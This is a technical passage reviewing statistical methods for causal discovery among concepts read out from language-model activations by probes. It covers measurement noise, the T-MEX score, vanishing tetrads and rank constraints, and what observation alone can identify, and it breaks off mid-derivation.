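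### A linear test fails on curved relations

Even with a perfect readout, a test that doesn't suit the data can mislead. Let B be the temperature relative to a comfortable level, scaled to a standard normal distribution. Electricity use (A) and complaints (C) both rise in heat and in cold, so let each equal B² plus its own independent noise with variance 1. Since B² has a variance of 2, A and C each have a variance of 3 and a covariance of 2, so their correlation is 0.67. B is uncorrelated with B² because hot and cold days cancel. Subtracting the best linear predictions of A and C based on B therefore removes none of their correlation, and their partial correlation is still 0.67, even though A and C are independent given B.

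With this test, PC deletes both true links, because A and C are each uncorrelated with B, and keeps the false link between A and C. The error is smaller when the relationships are less curved. For example, if A and C each equal B + 0.3B² plus noise, the false partial correlation between A and C given B is 0.15.

The remedy is a test that can detect nonlinear dependence. Ni points to kernel tests, which check for dependence between flexible functions of the variables. With a perfect readout of B and enough data, such a test would show that A and C are independent given B. It would not correct the errors caused by noise or mixing, because the dependence in those examples really exists in the readouts.

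### When a readout can stand in for its concept

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, offer a general way to describe these failures. They treat the outputs of a trained model, which could be a set of probe readouts, as measurements of hidden causal variables:

$$\hat{Z}_j = h_j\big(Z_{\mathrm{pa}(j)}\big).$$

Here h_j is the *measurement function*, and pa(j) lists the causal variables that enter it. Noise counts as another hidden variable. A measurement is *exclusive* if only one causal variable enters it, so the readout X + 0.3Y is not exclusive. A perfect readout of temperature is exclusive, even if it returns the temperature cubed.

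Whether an exclusive measurement is good enough depends on the calculation. Yao and colleagues call a measurement *causally valid* for a calculation g if replacing the true variables Z with their measurements Ẑ leaves the result unchanged (g(Z) = g(Ẑ)).

Most measurements are not valid for estimating the size of an effect. Suppose one more millimetre of rain raises wetness by 0.5. If the rain probe returns half the rainfall and the wetness probe returns three times the wetness, the estimated effect is 0.5 × 3/0.5 = 3. Both readouts are exclusive and free of noise, but the estimate depends on their scales, which are arbitrary for probes. A correct estimate requires measuring the cause and the effect in their own units.

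Confounders are easier to handle. Suppose the season affects both sprinkler use and slipperiness, and someone wants to know how much sprinklers contribute to slipperiness. Adjusting for the season means comparing days in the same season. If the season readout is any invertible function of the season, days with equal readouts are in the same season, so adjusting for the readout gives the same comparison. Several readouts may even mix several confounders, as long as the readouts together determine all the confounders. Yao and colleagues show that an invertible function of an instrument (a variable that affects the outcome only through the treatment) is also an instrument.

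Replacing every concept with an invertible function of itself also leaves all independences unchanged, so PC with a flexible enough test would return the same graph. A probe can therefore return log odds instead of probabilities without affecting the graph. Reducing a readout to yes or no can cause errors, because that step can't be inverted. In the rain example, suppose the wetness probe is perfect but the auditor records only whether wetness is above average. The partial correlation between rain and slipperiness is then 0.39, which is worse than with the noisy probe.

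### Scoring readouts with T-MEX

When concepts cause one another, the usual measures of probe quality can't be used to determine whether a readout reflects only its own concept. If Z₂ = aZ₁ + e, a perfect readout of Z₁ also predicts Z₂, with an R² (share of variance explained) of a²Var(Z₁)/(a²Var(Z₁) + Var(e)). This R² is close to 1 when the noise e is small, even though none of Z₂ is mixed into the readout.

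Yao and colleagues propose the Test-based Measurement Exclusivity score, or T-MEX, to deal with this. It compares two tables. The first, V, has a 1 where readout j should measure concept i and a 0 elsewhere. The second, Ŵ, is estimated from a sample in which both the readouts and the true values of all concepts are known. It has a 1 where a statistical test finds that readout j still depends on concept i given all the other concepts, and a 0 elsewhere. The score is the number of positions where the two tables differ, so lower is better.

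The test requires knowing the other concepts. Among days with the same rainfall, a pure rain readout does not vary with wetness. If it does, the readout is also picking up wetness.

Perfect readouts will not always score zero, because tests make mistakes. With a false-positive rate α and a power of at least β (the chance of detecting a real dependence), the expected score for N concepts and M readouts that match V is at most

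$$\alpha\,(MN - \lVert V\rVert_1) + (1-\beta)\,\lVert V\rVert_1 ,$$

where ‖V‖₁ is the number of ones in V. For ten exclusive probes on ten concepts, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.8, the bound is 0.05 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.5. A score of five would then be no evidence against the probes. Yao and colleagues recommend a correction for multiple tests when all of them use the same sample.

Their simulation has five variables with linear effects. The aim is to estimate the effect of Z₄ on Z₅, which Z₁ confounds. Z₁ is hidden, so the estimate has to adjust for a learned readout of it. Model A is fully trained, Model B stopped after 51 training steps, and Model C is Model A's readout with 0.2Z₂ − 0.1Z₃ added. The averages over 50 datasets of 4,096 samples were:

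| Model | T-MEX | R² for Z₁ | R² for Z₂ | R² for Z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fully trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| B, barely trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| C, deliberately mixed | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

Model A's score is about what a perfect readout would get, since two tests at the 5% level produce 0.1 false positives on average. Its R² values of 0.75 and 0.80 for the other two variables are exactly what the simulation's equations imply for a perfect readout of Z₁. Model C contains Z₂ by construction but predicts it less well than Model A does, so ranking the two models by R² gives the wrong order.

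The error in the estimated effect rose with T-MEX. In the equations, the true effect is 1, and ignoring the confounder gives an estimate of 1.5. If Model A's readout is −Z₁, which reproduces the R² values in the table, adjusting for Model C's readout gives about 1.2. So adjusting for a readout that explains 94% of the confounder's variance removes only a little over half of the bias, partly because Z₂ is itself an effect of the outcome.

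The second experiment used videos of ants from a randomised trial of exposure to a pathogen. The outcome was whether the ants groomed each other, which people had labelled in only some of the videos. Yao and colleagues trained 2,400 classifiers to label the rest, kept those with over 80% accuracy, and tested whether each one's predicted label still depended on exposure once the true label was known. Classifiers for which they found no such dependence gave effect estimates closer to the truth, with a p-value of 0.0047 for the difference. The p-value probably overstates the evidence, because the 2,400 classifiers are 240 settings with ten random seeds each, all fitted to the same videos, and so are far from independent. The kind of error would matter for probes too, since a classifier can be accurate overall and still make different mistakes in the treated and untreated groups, which biases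 the comparison between them.

A correct graph does not prove that the readouts are exclusive. In another simulation, Yao and colleagues mixed Z₂ into the readout of Z₁ and then ran LiNGAM, a causal discovery method for linear effects with non-normal noise. It still recovered the right graph in 77 of 100 cases. However, this was an easy test because Z₂ had so little noise that it was nearly a multiple of Z₁, so mixing it in changed little except the readout's scale.

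### What T-MEX would require for language-model probes

To compute T-MEX for probes on a language model, an auditor would need the true value of every concept for every text in the sample. The simplest way to get these values is to generate the texts from a known causal model, first choosing whether it rained, whether the sprinkler ran and how wet the street was, and then writing a text that conveys all three. Like a probe's training data, the sample also needs enough texts in which rain or wetness occurs without the other for a test to distinguish them.

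Human labels are an alternative, but errors in them cause the same noise problem. Suppose a rain readout is perfect, rain and wetness correlate at 0.8, and the labels for rain have a reliability of 0.8. Given the labels, the readout and wetness have a partial correlation of 0.51, so T-MEX would count this perfect probe as mixed.

Labels may also be the wrong standard for judging a probe, because a label records what the text implies, while the probe is supposed to measure what the network represents. If the network misreads a text, a faithful readout will disagree with the label. If these misreadings depend on other concepts (for example, if the network tends to infer rain from any mention of puddles), T-MEX would count the network's tendency as a fault in the probe. T-MEX also doesn't test concepts that the auditor left off the list.

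A weaker check is possible without true values. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, imagines two thermometers that each learned their calibration from data. Both pass the usual accuracy tests, but their readings differ by an amount that varies with the temperature, which undermines the claim that either reliably measures temperature. Žliobaitė's criterion, measurement stability, requires equally acceptable versions of an instrument to agree wherever the quantity means the same thing. An auditor could retrain a probe on fresh examples and compare the readouts on new kinds of text. Disagreement would be a warning, but agreement would prove little because all the probes may have learned the same correlation from similar training sets.

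### Discovery methods that allow for measurement error

Some discovery methods account for noisy measurements. In the basic problem, each concept has one readout, equal to the concept plus independent noise, and the task is to recover the graph among the concepts. Zhang and colleagues identify the unknown size of the noise as a main difficulty. In the rain example, someone who knows the reliability is 0.8 can divide the readout's correlations by √0.8, which restores them to 0.8 and the partial correlation to zero. But assuming a reliability of 0.9 leaves a false partial correlation of 0.16, and assuming 0.7 produces one of −0.34. *An Upper Bound for Random Measurement Error in Causal Discovery* (2018) therefore works with a bound on the noise and carries the uncertainty through to the partial correlations.

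Probes have an advantage here because researchers can estimate their reliability from labelled examples. That estimate is useful only if the labels are accurate and the probe is equally reliable on the labelled examples and the texts under study.

The assumption of independent noise is harder to satisfy, because probes on the same activation vector share any noise in that vector. If the readouts of two independent concepts each have a reliability of 0.8 and their errors correlate at 0.5, the readouts correlate at 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which is enough to produce a false link between the concepts in a large sample. Knowing each probe's reliability would not reveal that the errors are correlated.

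Independence tests are nearly useless when the noise is unknown. Dai and colleagues prove that two noisy measurements can be independent given a third only if the underlying variables are independent without conditioning on the third. The PC algorithm therefore links every pair among five concepts, whether the true graph is a chain or has all possible arrows.

Noise that does not follow a normal distribution provides a way forward in linear systems. In the chain A → B → C, let C = bB + ε_C, and let the readouts be A′ = A + e_A, B′ = B + e_B and C′ = C + e_C. Then

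$$bB' - C' = b\,e_B - \varepsilon_C - e_C ,$$

which contains nothing from A and is therefore independent of A′. No combination of A′ and B′ is independent of C′, and no combination of A′ and C′ is independent of B′, so A must come first. With normal noise the asymmetry disappears, because any two variables can be combined to be uncorrelated with the third, and uncorrelated normal variables are independent. Dai and colleagues build a discovery method on this idea. It returns the concepts in ordered groups, with earlier groups causing later ones, but does not settle everything within a group.

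Yang, Kiyavash and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Linear Latent Variable Models Subject to Measurement Error*, show what linear methods can determine once the separate noise sources have been recovered, which is possible if they are all non-normal. If no causal effects cancel out exactly, the data determine the ordered groups but not all the arrows between them. Ruling out some further coincidences determines those arrows too, but not which member of a group causes the others, because a concept with no effects passes its own noise to a single readout, exactly as measurement error would, and no amount of data separates the two. A later paper, *Causal Discovery in Linear Models with Unobserved Variables and Measurement Error* (2024), treats unobserved variables and measurement error together, and *Distributional Equivalence in Linear Non-Gaussian Latent-Variable Cyclic Causal Models*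 (2026) studies which linear models with hidden variables and feedback loops are indistinguishable.

Relations among concepts are usually nonlinear, and there is less evidence about that case. *Assumption violations in causal discovery and the robustness of score matching* (Montagna, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) compared 11 methods on simulated data, mostly with nonlinear effects. None of the methods is designed to handle measurement error. On dense graphs of 20 variables, with noise variance at 0.8 times the variable's own (a reliability of 0.56), most did no better than random guessing. Three methods based on the score function, the gradient of the log probability density, still recovered much of the causal order, but their graphs were only slightly better than random ones. The paper attributes this robustness to a tendency for variables that don't affect any others to have smaller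 scores. That may not carry over to probes, because a probe's scale is arbitrary and rescaling its readout rescales the score.

*RECLAIM* (Sethuraman and Fekri, 2026) handles nonlinear effects, feedback loops and measurement noise together. One version of the method models the observations as a matrix times the hidden variables, plus normally distributed noise. In simulations with ten hidden variables, it performed poorly with ten measurements and almost perfectly with twelve or more. On real protein measurements, its graph needed 19 changes to match the accepted one, compared with 21 and 22 for two rivals. A third rival, which allows for noise but uses no interventions and assumes no loops, also needed 19. The accepted graph has no loops, so any loop that RECLAIM correctly finds counts as an error.

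An auditor is unlikely to lack the measurements RECLAIM needs, because an activation vector has many entries. But RECLAIM also requires the matrix H to be known in advance, and its guarantee requires at least one hard intervention on every hidden variable. Probe readouts alone provide neither the matrix nor the interventions. Several indicators of each concept can replace some of this knowledge, and *Hessian Rank Constraint for Learning Structure of Nonlinear Latent Variable Models* (2026) extends that approach to nonlinear measurements.

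## Using several probes per concept

A second probe for the same concept can make it unnecessary to know how noisy the first one is. Suppose two readouts of wetness are B′ = B + e₁ and B″ = B + e₂, and the two noise terms are independent of each other and of everything else. The variance of each readout includes its noise, but their covariance is just the variance of wetness, because the noise terms have nothing in common. In the chain from rain (A) through wetness (B) to slipperiness (C), where one noisy wetness probe produced a false link, an auditor can now use the two readouts in different places:

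$$\det\begin{pmatrix}\mathrm{Cov}(A,B'') & \mathrm{Cov}(A,C)\\ \mathrm{Cov}(B',B'') & \mathrm{Cov}(B',C)\end{pmatrix} = \det\begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 0.64\\ 1 & 0.8\end{pmatrix} = 0 .$$

This determinant is zero exactly when A and C have no partial correlation given wetness itself. This is true for any amount of noise, even if the readouts of A and C also have independent noise.

Social scientists have long measured things this way. *Measuring Latent Causal Structure* (Silva, 2018) gives the example of a country's level of industrialisation, which nobody can observe directly but affects its gross national product, its energy use per person and the share of its workers in industry. These three quantities are indicators of industrialisation. An indicator is pure if only one hidden variable affects it, no other indicator affects it, and its error is independent of the other indicators' errors.

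### Vanishing tetrads

Let four readouts measure one concept L, each with its own strength (or "loading") λ and its own noise, so that X_i = λ_i L + ε_i. The covariance of any two is λ_iλ_j Var(L), and therefore

$$\sigma_{12}\,\sigma_{34} = \sigma_{13}\,\sigma_{24} = \sigma_{14}\,\sigma_{23},$$

where σ₁₂ is the covariance of the first and second readouts. All three products equal λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄Var(L)², whatever the loadings and the noise. Each equality is a vanishing tetrad.

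Tetrads can show which readouts belong together. Let X₁ to X₄ measure rain and Y₁ and Y₂ measure wetness, with all loadings and both concepts' variances equal to 1 and a correlation of 0.8 between the concepts:

| Four readouts, in order | σ₁₂σ₃₄ | σ₁₃σ₂₄ | σ₁₄σ₂₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂, X₃, X₄ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁, X₂, X₃, Y₁ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| X₁, X₂, Y₁, Y₂ | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Only the last row shows that there are two concepts. Three rain readouts and one wetness readout pass the test because the wetness readout behaves like a weaker indicator of rain.

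Silva, Scheines and colleagues (2006) turned such patterns into a search procedure in *Learning the Structure of Linear Latent Variable Models*. One of its rules uses three X's and three Y's. If X₁, X₂, X₃ and Y₁ satisfy all three tetrads, and so do X₁, Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃, but σ(X₁,X₂)σ(Y₁,Y₂) differs from σ(X₁,Y₂)σ(X₂,Y₁), then X₁ and Y₁ cannot measure the same concept. If they did, that concept would account for the correlations in both sets of four, and the last two products would be equal.

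The procedure first treats any two correlated readouts as if they may share a hidden cause, and uses rules like this one to separate pairs. It then forms groups from the pairs that remain, drops readouts that violate the tetrads their group implies, and keeps only groups of three or more, each of which represents one hidden variable. A second stage runs determinant tests like the one for rain and slipperiness and passes the results to PC or a similar algorithm. With unlimited data, the output is the correct equivalence class of graphs over the hidden variables represented by these groups. The proof assumes that the graph has no cycles, that no readout affects a hidden variable, that all relations are linear and that no effects cancel exactly.

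Silva and colleagues compared the procedure with factor analysis, the standard way of finding hidden variables, on simulated data in which half the indicators were impure. With 200 samples, factor analysis produced about one false hidden variable for every real one, and the procedure produced almost none. Recovering the graph was harder. For a structure with four hidden variables, five of ten runs had no false links at 200 samples, and seven of ten had none at 10,000.

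Requiring purity can mean discarding most of the measures. In a survey of 127 students about stress, depression and religious coping, the procedure kept about a dozen of 61 questions. The original researcher's model, which used all 61, failed a test of fit, while the reduced model passed (p = 0.28). An auditor who trains twenty probes for a concept might likewise end up with four.

Silva and colleagues also warn that the method is not useful in practice when most measurements are indicators of most hidden variables. The raw entries of an activation vector probably have this problem, since every concept can affect every entry in x = Hz. Probes could help because each is meant to undo the mixing for one concept.

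### Nonlinear relations between concepts

Silva and colleagues (2006) assume that the concepts affect each other linearly, but grouping the readouts does not require this assumption. *Generalized Measurement Models* (Silva and Scheines, 2005) allows the hidden variables to depend on each other in any way, including through feedback loops, as long as each indicator is a linear function of its causes plus independent noise. The rule above remains valid in this setting, but another of the procedure's three rules does not, so the procedure may separate fewer groups.

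Some restriction on the indicators is unavoidable. Silva and Scheines cite a 1981 result by Suppes and Zanotti that, if both the functions and the graph are arbitrary, one can always find a model with hidden variables that fits the data.

A more general theorem explains why linear indicators are enough. A *trek* between two readouts is a pair of directed paths that start at the same variable and end at the two readouts. For example, rain → (rain readout) and rain → wetness → (wetness readout) form a trek. Let A and B be two groups of readouts, and let C_A and C_B be sets of variables such that every trek from A to B passes through C_A on its way to A or through C_B on its way to B. Sullivant and colleagues proved in 2010 that, in linear models without cycles, such sets with r members in total guarantee

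$$\mathrm{rank}\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B) \le r .$$

If no such sets exist, some choice of coefficients gives a higher rank. The rank of a matrix is its number of linearly independent rows. When one row of a two-by-two matrix is a multiple of the other, the matrix has rank one and its determinant is zero. A vanishing tetrad is therefore the simplest case of this trek separation theorem.

*Calculation of Entailed Rank Constraints in Partially Non-Linear and Cyclic Models* (Spirtes, 2013) extends the guarantee to nonlinear and cyclic relations among the hidden variables. The constraint still holds if every step on the paths from the separating sets down to the readouts is linear and not part of a cycle.

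The proof is short when the separating set lies on one side. If the readouts in A equal ΛC plus terms uncorrelated with B, where C is the vector of separating variables and Λ is the matrix of loadings, then Cov(A, B) = Λ Cov(C, B). A product of matrices cannot have a higher rank than either factor, so the rank of Cov(A, B) is at most the number of variables in C.

For example, let L₁ follow a standard normal distribution and let L₂ = L₁³ plus independent noise. Their covariance is the average of L₁⁴, which is 3. Two probes measure L₁ with loadings 1 and 0.8, and two measure L₂ with loadings 1 and 0.5. The covariances between the two pairs are

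$$\begin{pmatrix}3 & 1.5\\ 2.4 & 1.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad 3\times1.2 - 1.5\times2.4 = 0 .$$

The second row is 0.8 times the first because the probes for L₁ differ only in their loadings and noise. The cubic relation changes the size of the covariances but not this proportion. The proportion would hold even if the probes for L₂ returned nonlinear functions of L₂, since only one of the two pairs of probes has to be linear in its concept.

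Curved readouts break the test when they appear on both sides. Suppose four readouts of a single L return L, L³, L and L³, each plus independent noise. With the first two on one side and the last two on the other, the covariances are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 3\\ 3 & 15\end{pmatrix},\qquad 1\times15 - 3\times3 = 6 .$$

The test would wrongly reject a single common cause. One cubic readout among four would not cause this error, because every way of pairing them leaves two linear readouts in one of the pairs.

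Silva and Scheines suggest interpreting such a failure by treating L³ as a second hidden variable that L causes, which makes all the readouts linear again. But L³ can't change unless L does, so an auditor might report an arrow between two "concepts" that are really one concept on two scales.

Spirtes tested the 2006 procedure on simulated data with five hidden variables and 25 indicators. When the relations among the hidden variables included cubic terms, the procedure found an average of 4.5 of the five groups at 1,000 samples, compared with 4.8 when the relations were linear. When the cubic terms were in the indicators instead, with coefficients averaging about a twentieth of the linear ones, it found 2.7 groups at 100 samples but only 0.7 at 1,000. It discarded more with larger samples because they made it more sensitive to small violations. The groups it did return were still mostly pure.

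The main weakness of covariance is that it can miss a relation entirely, as in the example of temperature and electricity use. If L₂ = L₁² plus noise, with L₁ still standard normal, then Cov(L₁, L₂) is zero. Every rain-type readout is then uncorrelated with every wetness-type readout, and the procedure finds no link however many probes and texts it has. Spirtes notes that a purely quadratic relation makes the covariance zero, but adding a linear term usually makes it nonzero. As rain increases, wetness levels off but never decreases, so the covariance would reveal their relation.

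### From groups of probes to arrows

Grouping readouts correctly is easier than recovering the graph. In a test of whether two concepts are independent given a third, the separating variable has to be the third concept. The relations between concepts then lie below that variable, so Spirtes's condition requires them to be linear as well, at least on one side.

In the milder temperature example from the previous section, electricity use (A) and complaints (C) each equal B + 0.3B² plus noise. With two linear readouts of the temperature B, the determinant from the start of this section becomes

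$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1.18\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} = -0.18 ,$$

so PC would keep a false link between A and C even though the second readout has removed the effect of noise. If only one of the two relations were curved, the determinant would be zero. Silva and colleagues acknowledged the problem in 2006. They had a method for grouping indicators of nonlinearly related variables, but called it "of limited use" because no consistent search method for graphs of continuous, nonlinear variables existed.

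Curvature matters less for yes-or-no concepts. If B can only be 0 or 1, the average of A given B is always a straight-line function of B, since a line passes through any two points. The determinant test is then exact for one separating concept, but it can fail with two. For example, if a street is wet whenever it rains (r = 1) or the sprinkler runs (s = 1), its wetness is r + s − rs, which is not linear because of the product rs. The readouts should stay continuous, because Silva and Scheines found in preliminary simulations that tetrad tests were unreliable when the observed variables were also binary.

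Later linear methods relax other requirements. *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) allows observed variables to affect each other and hidden ones. *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models* (2026) looks for the graph with the best overall score instead of using a series of separate tests.

*Hessian Rank Constraint for Learning Structure of Nonlinear Latent Variable Models* replaces the covariance matrix so that indicators can be nonlinear. Its test uses the cross-Hessian, a matrix that records how the slope of the readouts' log density in one readout changes as another readout changes. When all variables are linear and normal, its rank equals that of the covariance matrix. More generally, it equals the covariance, given the readouts, between the slopes for group A and the slopes for group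 B:

$$H_{A,B} = \mathrm{Cov}\big(\nabla_a \log p(a\mid Z),\; \nabla_b \log p(b\mid Z)\,\big|\,a,b\big),$$

where Z stands for the separating variables. If the slopes are linear in Z, the rank cannot exceed the number of those variables.

Whether a curved readout meets this condition depends on whether its noise is added before or after the curve is applied. The readout exp(L + noise) meets it, and so would a probe that converts noisy log odds into a probability. The readout L³ + noise does not. With standard normal noise, the slopes for the readouts L and L³ in the earlier example are L − x₁ and L³ − x₂, so the matrix again depends on two different functions of L and has rank two. If the noise is small, the test is approximately right, because the readouts almost determine L and L³ is nearly a straight line over the narrow range that remains. The condition also applies to the whole path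 from the separating concept to the readout, so a strongly curved relation between concepts can violate it.

In simulations with five kinds of nonlinear indicators and four hidden variables, the method recovered the equivalence class with an average F1 score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. The best rival scored 0.44, and the covariance method of Silva and colleagues scored 0.21. With ten hidden variables, the new method still scored 0.92. Its guarantee for the graph assumes that the grouping is correct and that every concept used as a separator has at least two pure indicators. *Identification of Nonlinear Latent Hierarchical Models* (2023) and *Differentiable Causal Discovery For Latent Hierarchical Causal Models* (2024) also require each hidden variable to have two pure children, here meaning variables with no other cause among the modelled variables.

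None of these methods can orient every arrow, because even with perfect groups and the right independence test they yield only an equivalence class of graphs. An auditor needs interventions, data from changing conditions, or further assumptions about the functions and noise to orient the rest. Using more probes per concept provides none of these, though it does improve estimates of how the concepts vary together. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) reviews such assumptions about functions and noise for two nonlinearly related variables.

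### Whether probes can be pure indicators

Probes satisfy some of the assumptions by design. A researcher computes the readouts outside the network, so they cannot affect its concepts. The labels also identify the concept each probe is supposed to measure, so the grouping procedure only has to check these assignments.

Independent errors are much harder to obtain. Suppose the activations are x = Hz + n, where the entries of the noise n are independent with variance σ². Two probes with weights w₁ and w₂ then have errors w₁·n and w₂·n, and the covariance of these errors is σ²(w₁·w₂). Two good probes for the same concept will usually have similar weights, so their errors will be correlated.

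One could try to give the probes independent errors by fitting them to different entries of the activation vector. If a concept adds equally to two entries with independent noise, the probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) both read it and have independent errors. Each is noisier than the probe (½, ½), which an ordinary fitting method would produce instead. One could likewise split a long activation vector into halves and fit one probe to each. But much of the "noise" in a trained network probably comes from other features, and a feature spread over many entries would affect both halves, so the probes' errors would be correlated.

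The damage depends on how the readouts share errors. Suppose the concept has variance 1 and each of four readouts has a reliability of 0.8, so its error variance is 0.25. If only two of the errors correlate, at 0.5, the covariance of those two readouts is 1.125 while the other covariances are 1. The tetrads fail, and the procedure can drop one of those two readouts. If all four errors correlate equally at 0.5, every covariance is 1.125 and all the tetrads hold, because the shared error has become part of the hidden variable that the readouts appear to measure. If the wetness probes in the rain example share errors in this way, the false partial correlation between rain and slipperiness falls only from 0.26 to about 0.16.

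Tetrads can also detect a probe that mixes concepts. Suppose one of three rain probes also responds to wetness, with a weight of 0.3. When the three probes are combined with a wetness readout, the tetrad products are 0.99, 1.10 and 0.99. The unequal products reveal the mixed probe, and unlike T-MEX, this test doesn't require the true values of rain or wetness. But, as with retrained probes, agreement is weak evidence if all the rain probes learned the same mixture. Tetrads can show that a group of readouts has a single source, but not that the source is rain.

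There are at least three ways to obtain readouts whose errors differ.

An auditor can train several probes for the same concept, such as rain, each on different sentences. This makes the errors due to small training sets independent, but the probes still read the same activations and share any noise in them. With enough labels from the same kind of text, the probes become identical. Varying the kind of text would help more, for example by using weather reports for one probe and dialogue for another, because probes that pick up different unwanted concepts will disagree in ways that tetrad tests can detect.

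**Different network layers.** Readouts from different layers are easy to collect. *What, Where, and How* (2026) trained probes for 24 programming constructs on a Qwen model and found accuracies of 97.6–99.7% across all 28 layers. These accuracies do not show whether the probes' errors are independent. The architecture suggests they are not, because each layer adds to the activations below it, so noise from earlier layers persists. If the layers between two probes add as much new noise as was already there, and the old noise passes through unchanged, the probes' errors correlate at about 0.71.

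Readouts from different layers may not measure the same quantity either. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) defines a "belief point" for each concept, the layer at which the average probe score for positive examples rises most in a single step. A probe before that point may capture a hint in the wording, while a probe after it may capture the model's conclusion. Suppose the readouts from four successive layers each depend only on the one before, with correlations of 0.9 between neighbours. The three products are 0.81, 0.66 and 0.66. Two readouts of one concept and two of another give the same pattern, so the procedure could split a single concept into an early and a late version.

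**Paraphrased prompts** are the most promising option because the network processes each paraphrase in a separate run, and noise from particular wording can differ between runs. Research on measurement already uses this idea. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) treats synonymous prompts as parallel forms of a test, though it studies models' answers, not their activations. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) recommends paraphrasing prompts and swapping in similar encoders to check social measures built from text embeddings.

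For causal discovery, the auditor should use a different paraphrase for every readout, because if the rain and wetness probes read the same run, their errors can correlate and make the two concepts look linked. Ten concepts with three readouts each would need thirty versions of every text. The versions should also differ systematically, for example by using the styles of a news report, a diary entry and a conversation. If the paraphrases are interchangeable, applying one probe to four of them gives readouts whose pairwise covariances are all equal, so the probe passes the tetrad test whatever it measures.

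Paraphrases leave two problems. First, if the model infers rain from any mention of puddles, and every paraphrase mentions puddles, the error appears in all of them. Second, readouts from separate runs cannot have caused one another inside the network, so the resulting graph would describe how the contents of the texts, as the network usually interprets them, vary together. Anything peculiar to a single run would count as noise, including an inference the network made only in that run.

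For a yes-or-no concept, the hidden variable could be the true answer or the network's degree of belief that the answer is yes. Using the true answer removes the problem with curved relations, but all the readouts then share an error whenever the text is ambiguous. That shared error disappears if the hidden variable is the degree of belief, but curvature matters again because belief is continuous.

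Low statistical power could also be a problem. In his simulations, Spirtes discarded datasets in which any two indicators correlated above 0.9 or below 0.09, because rank tests perform poorly near those extremes. Correlations between good probes for closely related concepts could easily exceed 0.9. If two concepts correlate at 0.95, for instance, the products of correlations that distinguish them from a single concept are 1 and 0.90.

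No published study appears to apply tetrads or other rank tests to linear probe readouts. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) observes that probing studies typically train one probe per concept, which leaves nothing for such a test to compare. The closest work uses other data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats several benchmarks as indicators of one capability and tests whether they correlate more with each other than with measures of other capabilities. In *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap* (2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues mention a feature inside a network as an example of a hidden variable that activations reflect. They use the rank method of Dong and colleagues to find hidden variables, but they apply it to questionnaires. Their other tests, on robots and a vehicle, involve no hidden variables.

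## What observation alone can identify

Suppose an auditor has a large sample of activations but no labels, probes or way to intervene. The activations are still x = Hz, where z contains causally related concepts and H is an unknown matrix. The auditor can learn part of the causal order from the activations if the relations between concepts are nonlinear, but can learn nothing about the causal graph if they are linear with Gaussian noise.

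### Linear relations with normal noise

Let u₁ and u₂ be independent standard normal noise terms. Let rain be z₁ = u₁ and wetness be z₂ = 0.8z₁ + 0.6u₂, and suppose the activations are x = (z₁, z₂). The activations are jointly normal with mean zero, so their covariance matrix contains everything that any amount of data could show. Both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.8. At least three explanations fit these numbers:

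| Relation between the concepts | Concepts | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Rain causes wetness | z₁ = u₁, z₂ = 0.8z₁ + 0.6u₂ | (z₁, z₂) |
| Wetness causes rain | z₂ = u₂, z₁ = 0.8z₂ + 0.6u₁ | (z₁, z₂) |
| None | z₁ = u₁, z₂ = u₂ | (z₁, 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂) |

Someone who could observe the concepts directly would at least know that rain and wetness are correlated. When H is unknown, the auditor cannot know even that, because mixing can produce the same correlation.

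The same happens with any number of concepts. The concepts can be written as z = Bu, where the matrix B follows from the linear causal equations, so the activations have covariance (HB)(HB)ᵀ. For any rotation Q, HBQ gives the same covariance as HB because QQᵀ is the identity matrix. Any other linear graph over the same number of concepts has its own matrix B′, and the mixing matrix H′ = HBQ(B′)⁻¹ makes H′B′ equal to HBQ. That graph then fits the data exactly as well as the true one, so the data cannot rule out any linear graph.

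Squires, Seigal and colleagues proved in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (2022) that one intervention on each hidden variable is enough to identify a linear model, and that distinct models fit equally well if any variable has no intervention. Non-normal noise would remove the freedom to rotate but not the freedom to choose B′, so methods that rely on such noise, including the one in *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025), also need data from several environments.

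### How curvature reveals a leaf

Suppose for the moment that the auditor can observe the concepts, and that each is a nonlinear function of its causes plus independent normal noise, z_i = f_i(pa_i) + ε_i, where ε_i has variance σ_i². The log density is then

$$\log p(z) = -\tfrac12 \sum_i \frac{\big(z_i - f_i(\mathrm{pa}_i)\big)^2}{\sigma_i^2} + \text{constant}.$$

The score function is the gradient of the log density, and its Jacobian, J, is the log density's matrix of second derivatives. The diagonal entry J_jj measures how sharply the log density curves along z_j.

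*Score matching enables causal discovery of nonlinear additive noise models* (Rolland, Cevher and colleagues, 2022) showed that this curvature identifies the leaves of the graph, the variables with no effects. A leaf appears only in its own term of the sum, as a square, so the second derivative with respect to it is −1/σ_j² everywhere. A variable that has effects also appears inside the nonlinear functions that determine them, so its second derivative changes from point to point. A variable is therefore a leaf exactly when its second derivative is constant.

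Take two variables, with z₁ standard normal and z₂ = z₁² plus standard normal noise. Along a direction v = (v₁, v₂), the second derivative of the log density is

$$v^\top J v = v_1^2\,(-1 + 2z_2 - 6z_1^2) + 4v_1v_2z_1 - v_2^2 .$$

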